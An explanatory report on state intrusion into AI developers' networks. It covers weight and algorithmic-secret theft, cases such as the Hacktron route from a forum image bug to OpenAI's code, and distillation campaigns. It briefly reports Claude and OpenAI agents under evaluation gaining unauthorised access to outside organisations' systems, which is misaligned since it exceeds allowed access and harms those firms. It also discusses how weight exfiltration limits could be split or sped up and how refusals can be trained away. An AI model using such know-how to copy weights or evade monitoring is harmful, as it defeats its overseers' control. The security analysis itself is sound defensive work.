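# State intrusion into AI developers' networks: the harms and the case for government investigation

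## What AI developers' networks hold and what counts as a state intrusion

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Its office network is much like any other large firm's, with chat, payroll and links to outside suppliers, but it also gives access to an AI model that a thief could copy whole and to the working notes for the next one. Foreign governments have an obvious interest in both. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his testimony to the US House intelligence committee, Feith calls the capabilities of the leading developers "prime targets for foreign intelligence services".

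### How a model is made and served

A model starts as an enormous table of random numbers. Training software feeds in a piece of text, has the model predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions on thousands of specialised chips, the numbers encode what the model has learned. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Then, in a shorter stage called post-training, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

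To serve the model, the developer loads copies of the finished weights onto its own servers or a cloud company's. The servers run each customer's message through the weights and send back an answer, but the customer never receives the weights. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it offers outsiders its most capable models through an API, a programming interface, to keep weights and source code under control. Some developers instead release open-weight models, and nobody needs to steal those weights because anyone can download them.

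### Where the valuable things sit

Weights are the easiest asset to identify because they are a discrete set of files, which a developer can keep on a few well-guarded servers. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, are harder to identify and protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts them by the stage at which they apply: designs, data strategies and training methods used before and during the main training run; techniques that improve a finished base model; and methods that make a model run faster or answer better in use. They range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. One training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing the code does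 not protect the other two copies.

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", as reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They said much of the research documentation was on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Researchers stress-tested new models in closed-off test environments called "sandboxes", which employees often modified without always checking the changes for security flaws. OpenAI replies that it has restricted access to sensitive work, now reviews its internal tools regularly, and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It also says the monorepo contains no weights.

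Internal engineering discussions (staff messages in tools such as Slack, meeting transcripts, bug reports, and incident reviews) contain algorithmic secrets in plain language. They also record vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker can use, that the company has found but not yet fixed.

Developers' networks also hold customers' conversations with the model, which are valuable for what they reveal about the customers. Credentials such as passwords, keys and login tokens are dangerous mainly because of the access they give. 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese portal's digest of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a July 2026 test of OpenAI's defences that shows how much access an outsider can gain this way. Researchers at a small security firm, Hacktron AI, found a flaw in how Discourse, the outside company that hosts OpenAI's community forum, handled certain image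 files. They had Anthropic's model Claude write code to exploit it. Inside the Discourse server they found users' login tokens that also worked on ChatGPT, some of them belonging to OpenAI employees. Through an employee's ChatGPT account, the researchers could read source code in OpenAI's monorepo.

People who know OpenAI's architecture told the Journal that the monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably not its weights. OpenAI agrees about the weights but suggests that the monorepo is less sensitive than those people described. Its statement covers only "much of" its most sensitive work, so both accounts may be true.

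In October, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools to government and business, spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then tried the commercial products that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. Its AI agents broke in through those products in less than twelve hours, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the Washington Post. The agents reached meeting records, pay details and Slack conversations about advanced models. Anthropic says that they did not reach customers' exchanges with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

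Suppliers further down the supply chain also hold model material. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, reported that hackers had used its internal credentials to enter customers' accounts and had in some cases reached datasets and unfinished models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that later that month someone broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks AI's servers. When asking who has broken into a developer's network, we therefore have to count the outside services that hold the developer's data or give access to its systems as part of that network.

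### What makes an intrusion a state intrusion

A state intrusion is unauthorised access to a network by or for a state. Access is unauthorised when the owner has not permitted it, or when someone permitted to enter one system uses that access to get into another. "By or for a state" covers a government's own hackers and outsiders who work for the government or sell to it.

A private company's break-in counts as a state intrusion if the company sells what it stole to a government, because the government ends up with the data and its money pays for the next break-in. In August 2026 the FBI blamed break-ins across the US federal government on a private Chinese company that, it said, sold the stolen information to China's intelligence services; Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) adds that Beijing denies that it engages in hacking. Such a company might break into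 an AI developer's network on its own initiative and find a buyer a month later. The access would be unauthorised from the start, but the state would become involved only at the sale, so nobody could classify the break-in correctly on the day it happened. A criminal who sells once, through a broker, to a buyer he doesn't know to be a government is a borderline case, and there finding out where the data went matters more than settling the label.

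When an insider, meaning an employee or contractor, misuses legitimate access, the first element is usually missing because the access is authorised. Where a company lets everyone with code access read nearly everything, an engineer recruited by a foreign service need not exceed his permissions to spy for it. If he opens a system that he has no right to open, or gives his password to the service's hackers and they log in, the access becomes unauthorised and the case becomes a state intrusion. Otherwise it is espionage but not a state intrusion. A US jury convicted the former Google engineer Leon Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. Feith also lists insider compromise and cyber penetration as separate threats.

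In a more recent case, the alleged spying did not use the network at all. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with intercepting oral communications. The recorder was in a USB port, but CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege he altered it to block any data transfer with the television. Any link to a state is also unproven. Prosecutors describe frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI initiative there, but National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential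 meetings* points out that the complaint does not establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in anything. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A government that watched only for state intrusions in the strict sense, which leaves out insiders, would miss much of what a foreign service can do. The twenty specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible ways for attackers at every skill level to obtain algorithmic secrets.

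Distillation by customers using false names is harder to classify. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which requires access to the service but no break-in. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that relied on proxy networks and fake accounts, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a similar warning from three US agencies. Distillation falls outside the definition of a state intrusion, however much it may harm the developer, because the customer receives the kind of answers that the company sells to anyone who pays and never reaches the systems that produce them. The accused are also companies, and someone would have to show their ties to their government case by case. One can still argue that permission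 obtained by a lie is not permission, and both headlines do use the word "attacks". Using the same false account to exploit a flaw and read other customers' conversations would be unauthorised access, whoever did it.

A security test differs from an intrusion because the developer has permitted it, within limits. Hacktron worked under an OpenAI programme that promises researchers a "safe harbour" from legal consequences, and OpenAI paid it $6,500. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reported flaws, but TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic accuses it of breaking the rules and not disclosing everything it did. If Anthropic is right, part of the access was unauthorised, but it still wouldn't be a state intrusion. Cathedral sells to the US military and government, and former government staff founded it,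 but selling to a government does not mean a firm always acts on that government's behalf. People familiar with the matter told the Post that Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security problems of American developers. Days later OpenAI announced a partnership in which Cathedral's researchers would challenge its defences, which removed any doubt about permission in OpenAI's case. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* reproduces the announcement.

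A developer's own AI agent can also break into another firm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Both cases involved unauthorised access to a network, but no state was involved. If an intelligence service had launched the same agents, the state element would have been met, because it depends on whom the operation serves, not on whether a person or a program typed the commands.

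### Access, copying and use

News reports often use the word "hack" for three different events: an intruder gains access to a system, copies data out of it without permission (exfiltration), or someone later uses the copy. Evidence of one is not evidence of the next. In the Hacktron test, the researchers had access to the monorepo and say they stopped once they saw that they could reach sensitive data. OpenAI's review found "limited" reading of metadata and code changes in its private repositories. Nobody has alleged theft or use of the data. A fourth kind of event is changing the system itself, which an intruder can do with write access. The researchers had also submitted a proposed edit to a documentation file, which OpenAI did not accept.

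The distinction between seeing an asset and taking it matters a great deal for weights. A large model's weights run to trillions of numbers, so an intruder who has only seen the directory has nothing until he transfers the files, which takes time and generates traffic that a defender might notice. The distinction disappears for a method that fits into a few sentences, because anyone who reads it has it. The same is true of discussions. When someone broke into an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress observed that a view of analysts' searches reveals US priorities "without ever touching a classified file" (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026).

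A stolen training method is of little use to a thief who lacks chips, data and engineers, although he can sell it to someone who has them. The use of stolen material is also the stage that outsiders are least likely to see, because it happens inside the thief's own laboratories.

### Why attribution is hard

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and for whom. An investigator can identify a contractor as the intruder without knowing who hired it, because a contractor may have several customers. An intrusion must also be noticed before anyone can attribute it. Fortune (2026) reports that two of the three organisations that Claude models entered told Anthropic they had not detected the activity.

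Intruders route their traffic through other people's machines and make it look ordinary, as the FBI says the Chinese company did. Analysts have traditionally identified intruders by their habits, such as favourite tools, working hours and recurring mistakes, and by assuming that only a few governments could carry out the hardest break-ins. Both kinds of clue are becoming less useful. If a new start-up's agents can reach Anthropic's Slack in half a day, the skill of a break-in is weaker evidence of who was behind it. An agent that writes fresh code for each target may also show fewer recognisable habits. In the opinion piece *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

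American intelligence agencies attach a confidence level to judgements of this kind. High confidence means good information from several sources, moderate means credible but thinly corroborated information, and low means fragmentary or doubtful information. The level rates the evidence, not the probability, so an agency can think a certain country was likely responsible but hold that view with low confidence. High-confidence judgements can still be wrong. Much of what reaches the public has no confidence level. After the breach of the CIA's open-source system, for example, people familiar with the inquiry said that early indicators pointed to China, but no official had named a culprit or said whether any data was gone. A formal government statement is stronger than a suspicion like this, though it seldom comes with the evidence. A criminal conviction is stronger still, but it establishes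 a person's guilt and may leave a state's role unresolved.

### The kinds of harm

A state that gets into a developer's network can do harm in five ways. It can copy the weights and run the model outside the developer's control. It can read the engineering discussions and learn how the developer builds its models and where its defences are weak. It can alter code, data or the model, or leave itself a way back in. It can expose users whose conversations and files the developer holds. And if the stolen material is good enough, and the state has the chips and people to exploit it, the theft can shift the balance of power between states.

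## What is publicly known about intrusions and attempts

A search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no public confirmation that any state has stolen the weights of a leading developer's model or broken into OpenAI or Anthropic. But states have broken into large software companies that also develop AI. Microsoft, which trains its own models, disclosed in January 2024 that a Russian state-sponsored group had been reading senior employees' email, and added in March that the hackers had reached some of its source code. Microsoft said the hackers were at first looking for what the company knew about them, so the case is weak evidence of how badly states want AI.

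The evidence about AI in particular is weaker. It is also easy to misread, because one incident usually involves several claims with different support, and confirming that a break-in happened does not confirm that a government ordered it. The victim may have confirmed the break-in, while a named agency or company alleges that a certain group did it and anonymous officials suspect that a government gave the order.

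### The suspected Chinese access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, for repairing security holes. In June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails against finding such flaws, to the public. On 12 June the Trump administration directed Anthropic to restrict both models to US citizens. The directive would have locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew the models from everyone.

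A day later, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter and wrote that it was unclear which organisation had access, how it got it, or how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about Fable and the export controls. The reply covers only what officials raised in those talks, so it falls short of a denial.

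David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, publicly gave a different explanation. He wrote that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to remove Fable's guardrails, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it. Amazon had reported the problem. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, thought the punishment was wildly out of proportion and compared the jailbreak to a speeding ticket. If the jailbreak was as minor as he thought, either officials overreacted or they had further reasons.

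A Washington Post article, republished by The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, gives a further reason. Two unnamed White House officials told the Post that the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had it. Anthropic took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut the firm off and had not withheld the name. Officials had been considering export controls for weeks by the time Amazon reported the jailbreak. One condition for lifting the controls was a full account of who had received Mythos.

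This telecommunications company may be what Albergotti's source had in mind, but neither article makes the connection. Even if both are accurate, they don't establish a break-in, because Anthropic had given the company access. If the company had lent its login to someone in China, or a hacker had stolen it, a Chinese agency could have used Mythos to look for flaws in other people's software and to train a model of its own on the answers. It would not have had the weights, since customers don't receive them.

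### What security companies and the FBI report

Security companies publish the most data on state hacking, and they also sell protection against it. In June The Washington Times (2026) reported that CrowdStrike, one of the largest of these companies, had attributed more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies to China-linked hackers, who particularly sought AI assets. The newspaper does not define an attack or give the period covered or the total number of attacks. Without the total, the percentage does not show how much hacking took place. The share would also rise if Russia and North Korea did less hacking. The figure covers technology companies in general, not just AI developers, and may include attacks that failed.

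CrowdStrike claims that some attacks succeeded. It says that China-linked hackers "maintained persistent access" to North American technology organisations, though the newspaper names none of them, and that one group's password spraying (trying one common password against many accounts to avoid lockouts) affected more than 340 American entities. CrowdStrike can see its customers' networks directly, which gives its claims some weight. But it also sells security, and its head of counter-adversary operations concluded that anyone building or adopting AI needs security "built in from the start".

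Google has an interest too, since it develops AI and sells security. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, told a House subcommittee on behalf of Google's threat intelligence group that the most advanced models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise". She said attackers instead target the software around the models, such as the code libraries and connectors that link a model to other programs. Her example was a criminal group that claimed to have tampered with popular code repositories, which could expose the keys customers use to reach AI services. The pattern she describes is credible even if one doubts that the models are "highly resilient", because Hacktron, Cathedral and whoever broke into Fireworks AI's cloud provider all got in through an outside product or supplier. She also reported that a suspected China-linked group had used AI agents to map and probe Asian technology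 firms, but she did not name the firms or say that the agents got in.

*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a group the security company Proofpoint calls TA419 wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank in February 2026, posing as a senior Anthropic employee and asking for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July the group posed as two former US officials and invited experts to join a made-up policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to trick people into giving up their passwords. Proofpoint links the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. It counted fewer than ten targets and concluded that the hackers wanted to know how the United States makes AI policy and weren't trying to steal technology. The article contains no evidence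 that they got into Anthropic's network.

In August the FBI formally accused a private Chinese company of hacking for profit. An accusation by a government is stronger evidence than any vendor's percentage. The victims that Semafor lists include the Federal Reserve, the US Senate and NASA, but no AI developer. The case matters here because it describes a market for hacking services. A company that can get into the Federal Reserve, and has an intelligence service as a customer, could presumably try OpenAI if the customer asked. An analyst told Reuters that the number of companies offering such niche services "has exploded" in the last decade.

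Thieves with some link to China already steal access to AI models, though from the models' customers. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available program that lets AI agents carry out most of a break-in by themselves. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that Amazon had watched ARTEX users through decoy computers and found them stealing login keys for AI models on a large scale, then using the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more. Amazon attributed the activity with moderate confidence to several "China-nexus" groups, a label that can include ordinary criminals.

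The most direct official accusation involving American AI developers concerns distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call this "unauthorized access", but they mean that the companies got around regional blocks and broke the terms of use. Even if the Chinese government was aware of the extraction, it did not necessarily order it.

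### The bug in the OpenAI conference room

OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a conference-room television on 30 September 2026, two days after somebody had hidden it wrapped in toilet paper. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan in the case on 9 October. In the US Department of Justice announcement, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of safeguarding American intellectual property "from foreign threats", and the FBI's director called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The complaint did not allege spying. Prosecutors wrote a few days later that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he meant to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

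Alfozan held a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby flew out the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official had bought. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) quotes a message from the royal who was recruiting him, saying that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. His lawyers respond that he was about to become an American citizen and had a naturalisation interview on 6 November.

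In mid-November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that the former OpenAI engineer had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers their filing of 23 November, which describes hundreds of audio files on his computer. Dozens were recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations in September, many of which touched on what "may be trade secrets". He had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet. During those weeks he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government.

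Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Financial Times, says the recordings total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI work tool, about the company's meetings with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry and with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. He was in touch with the communications minister.

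Judge Alex Tse granted Alfozan bail on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers portray him as an over-curious tinkerer. The court has set his trial for 20 January.

Asking about OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia and keeping in touch with the kingdom's minister would fit someone spying for the kingdom, but also an engineer seeking a senior job at Humain. A jury convicted the former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo in 2022 of spying for Saudi officials, which makes the suspicion plausible but isn't evidence against Alfozan. An insider can also seek private gain while benefiting a foreign country. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports prosecutors' claim that Leon Ding uploaded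 over 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of them his own. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. On the evidence so far, his is an insider case, and nobody has charged a state with anything.

### The Hacktron test

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI is the best-documented entry into a leading developer's private code, and no state was involved. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) dates the start of the work to 23 July. The researchers were in the codebase two days later, and the news came out on 18 September.

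Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* explains what opened a route from the community forum to the code. The forum's server used outdated software to open a profile picture the researchers had uploaded. The software wrote past the end of the memory set aside for the image, which let the researchers run their own commands on the server. The forum's login tokens then worked on ChatGPT because of a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one login work across several services. The last link was an employee's ChatGPT account connected to GitHub, where the private code was.

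The intrusion took a few hours of work and less than $3,000 of AI usage, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026). An older Claude model failed to write the code for the image attack, but a newer one, Opus 5, succeeded. A hostile state might not get the same result for the same money, because the researchers used a version of Claude with relaxed restrictions that Anthropic provides to approved security testers. But a state can hire people to write such code by hand, and it can spend far more than $3,000.

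OpenAI closed the holes within 14 hours of the report. It paid a bounty only for the flaw in its login system, because the forum software was formally outside the bounty programme. Its permission for the test was therefore less complete than "authorised" suggests. The route into the code was open before Hacktron found it, and the test does not show whether anyone else had used it.

### Denials, and hacking in the other direction

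China has issued general denials of hacking and rejected American accusations many times. A government would deny spying whether or not it did it, so these denials carry little weight either way. The details of each accusation deserve more attention, such as whether the accuser has named a victim, explained the attribution or brought charges. Apart from the distillation advisory, American accusers have mostly done none of these things in cases involving AI developers.

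It is not publicly known whether Western states have broken into Chinese AI developers. They have the means, and they have reportedly hacked a Chinese technology company before. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had entered Huawei's servers. This is not evidence of a break-in at DeepSeek or Alibaba. But the accusations about AI come overwhelmingly from American companies and officials, who have no reason to publicise their own side's operations, so most published accusations would be against other states even if Western states hacked just as often.

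### How the claims grade

| Claim | Who stands behind it | State role | Developer's network entered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian group in Microsoft's email and code | Confirmed by Microsoft | Alleged by Microsoft | Yes |
| China-linked access to Mythos (Albergotti; The Spokesman-Review) | Unnamed sources | Suspected | Not claimed |
| Chinese attacks on technology firms (The Washington Times) | Alleged by CrowdStrike | Alleged | No victim named |
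| AI agents probing Asian technology firms (Joyce) | Alleged by Google | Suspected | No victim named |
| False Anthropic employee (Stan) | Alleged by Proofpoint | Alleged | No |
| Chinese contractor (Semafor) | Alleged by the FBI | Alleged, as buyer | No developer named |
| Distillation (NSA, CISA and FBI) | Alleged by three agencies | "Awareness" only | No |
| Recordings at OpenAI (Hindustan Times) | Recorder confirmed by OpenAI; the rest alleged by prosecutors | Not charged | No, an insider |
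| Hacktron test (Tom's Hardware) | Confirmed by both sides | None | Yes |
| Fireworks AI breaches (UNN) | Confirmed by the company | Culprits unidentified | Yes, at a supplier |

The Fireworks AI breaches come closest to model theft, since the intruders reached partly built models. Nobody has publicly linked the breaches to a government.

### Why the record is thin

Victims often fail to notice intrusions. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic did better against the start-up Cathedral in October, but its monitoring caught only some of the agents' activity before Cathedral reported itself, according to 24 Chasa. A spy would not report himself, and one with useful access would work more slowly to avoid detection and keep it.

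A developer that notices a break-in usually has no duty under American law to tell the public. The best-known disclosure rules cover particular kinds of harm, such as the exposure of personal data or an event that matters to a listed company's shareholders, and the theft of a training method from a private company may fall under neither. News of Hacktron's entry came nearly eight weeks afterward, and the New York Times reported the 2023 break-in at OpenAI's internal messaging system more than a year after it happened. Developers do share some of what they know with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keeps a private channel for information on threats and vulnerabilities. Chris Meserole, who testified alongside Joyce, runs the forum.

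Governments withhold details for a different reason, to protect their intelligence sources. If the United States explained how it knows that a Chinese agency has a certain file, it might have to reveal that it has a source inside the agency or is reading the agency's traffic, and would then lose that access. It is similarly cautious about break-ins at its own agencies. Hackaday reports that after the November breach of the CIA's open-source system, the public learned little more than that the matter had "been resolved".

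### What the silence is worth

The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that none has happened if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights at 20 per cent. If such a theft had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, continued silence should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent, but if it had a 30 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent. People who disagree about whether the record is reassuring probably disagree mostly about how likely a theft is to become public.

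The chance that a theft of model weights would become public is probably not very low. American agencies have accused China by name over distillation and over the hacked federal networks, and a proven theft of weights would be a far bigger story that many officials would want to tell. The size of the weights also makes copying them easier to detect. If the silence is instead treated as proof of the thieves' stealth, no evidence could count against the claim that a theft occurred.

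But these reasons apply much more to weights than to anything else a developer holds. If states were regularly reading AI developers' Slack messages, the public record might look much as it does now.

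## What a thief gains from stolen model weights

Once an intruder can read a developer's model weights, the main remaining protection is the size of the files. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, if each weight is stored in one byte. A thief would need about 23 hours to copy the files over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which many homes have. At 1 megabit a second, copying them would take about 97 days.

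Copying the weights slowly is easier to hide than copying them quickly, but the thief must keep access to the network for about three months. If someone cuts off that access after 60 days, the thief has about three-fifths of the model, which probably won't work.

### Why developers limit outgoing traffic

A developer can prevent a fast copy by capping how much data leaves its servers. Anthropic said in May 2025 that such caps turn the size of the weights into an advantage for the defender, because stealing them takes unusual bandwidth, which security systems can block. It did not claim to have reached this point yet, but it expected to set limits so low that a thief could hardly finish before being detected, even if he had "significantly compromised our systems" in other ways.

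*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) suggested a much tougher limit for models that need protection from states. Hardware, such as a deliberately slow cable, would limit all data leaving an installation to perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, so a thief would need twenty years to take one copy. For the model above, the cap is about 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than a 1990s dial-up modem but enough for roughly 400 tokens of text a second at four bytes per token.

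A popular service produces far more text than that. Its developer would need many installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, and a thief inside twenty of them could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and finish within a year. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought rate limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a cap is a small burden on a model that a few researchers use internally and a large one on a model that answers millions of customers.

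Transfers could also be faster than the times above. Storing each weight in half a byte, as many people already do to save memory, would halve those times, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that heavier compression makes theft easier still. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) points out that checks on what the model sends out can slow bulk theft but can't close the channel, because a server has to send answers.

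A thief with physical access doesn't need a network, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief may also be able to avoid the guarded servers by finding a less protected copy elsewhere. In the undated talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, which works on protecting AI data centres from states, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expected developers to end the practice.

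### Running the copy

RAND lists only two things a thief needs to run stolen weights, computing power and the model's architecture. The thief might work out the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, from the structure of the files. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4.

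In practice, all 1.05 terabytes should sit in the memory of the chips that run the model. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.13 terabytes, so the model would fit but leave little room for the text it is working on. Two such servers would leave ample room. The thief also needs serving software, which splits the model across the chips and coordinates their work. Free packages do this for published models, and a few skilled engineers could probably adapt one to an unfamiliar design. A state could meet all these requirements. Feith calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint", but a shortage of chips matters much more to someone who wants to serve a whole country than to an intelligence unit that wants a few working copies.

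A thief who steals only a model's weights gets the current model but not the developer's method for training the next one. The weights don't include the training data, the code, or the failed experiments that taught the developer what works.

The thief can still improve the stolen model by training it further on his own material, such as intercepted documents or military manuals, for a small fraction of what the original training cost. He can also use it to train another model, which is called distillation. With the weights, he doesn't need fake accounts to do this, and it works better because he sees the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, while a customer usually sees only the text.

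### What the developer can no longer do

A developer that runs its own model can try to stop misuse by training the model to refuse, passing questions and answers through separate filters (which Anthropic calls "classifier-based guards"), keeping logs, suspending accounts and withdrawing the model. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The other safeguards rely on separate software on other machines, so a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to defeat them.

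When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access, but the company could not have switched off a stolen copy. If most of Fable's guardrails are filters separate from the model, stealing the public model would give a thief much of what Anthropic withheld from the public.

The remaining safeguard is the model's refusals, which are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so anyone who holds the weights can change them with further training. Most of the public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose users hold the weights, as a thief would. In August 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that anyone can modify and share such models without oversight, and that no current technique guarantees safety, though combining several reduces the risk.

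A sturdier method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and does not have to refuse requests for it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, removing the intended knowledge and little else, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training. These models are specialised, and the result may not apply to a large general model. A thief would need the removed material to restore the knowledge, but a state with a weapons programme is more likely to have it than anyone else.

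A company can't recall a copied file, although it can change a stolen password or patch a flaw. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted it for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both models got out through people who had permission to use them. Neither leak caused a catastrophe, but by the standards of 2026 the models couldn't do much harm.

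A state that stole a leading model would have good reasons to keep it secret, since sharing it would help rivals and might expose the theft, but governments sometimes lose control of secret tools. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. North Korean hackers built one of them into WannaCry, malicious software that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to figures RAND cites. Microsoft had already issued a patch that protected every computer that installed it from that tool, but no comparable patch exists for a leaked model that can look for new flaws.

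### What the newest models can do

How much a theft matters depends on what the model can do, and official tests in 2026 gave much stronger reasons for concern than earlier ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview, the April version of Mythos, was the first model to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

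A month later, a newer version of the same model finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range focused on industrial systems, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten.

These test networks are easier to attack than real ones. The model starts with access, no defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore draws conclusions only about small, poorly defended networks. Many organisations have networks like that, and a thief with a stolen copy of the model could attack thousands of them at once for the price of the chips.

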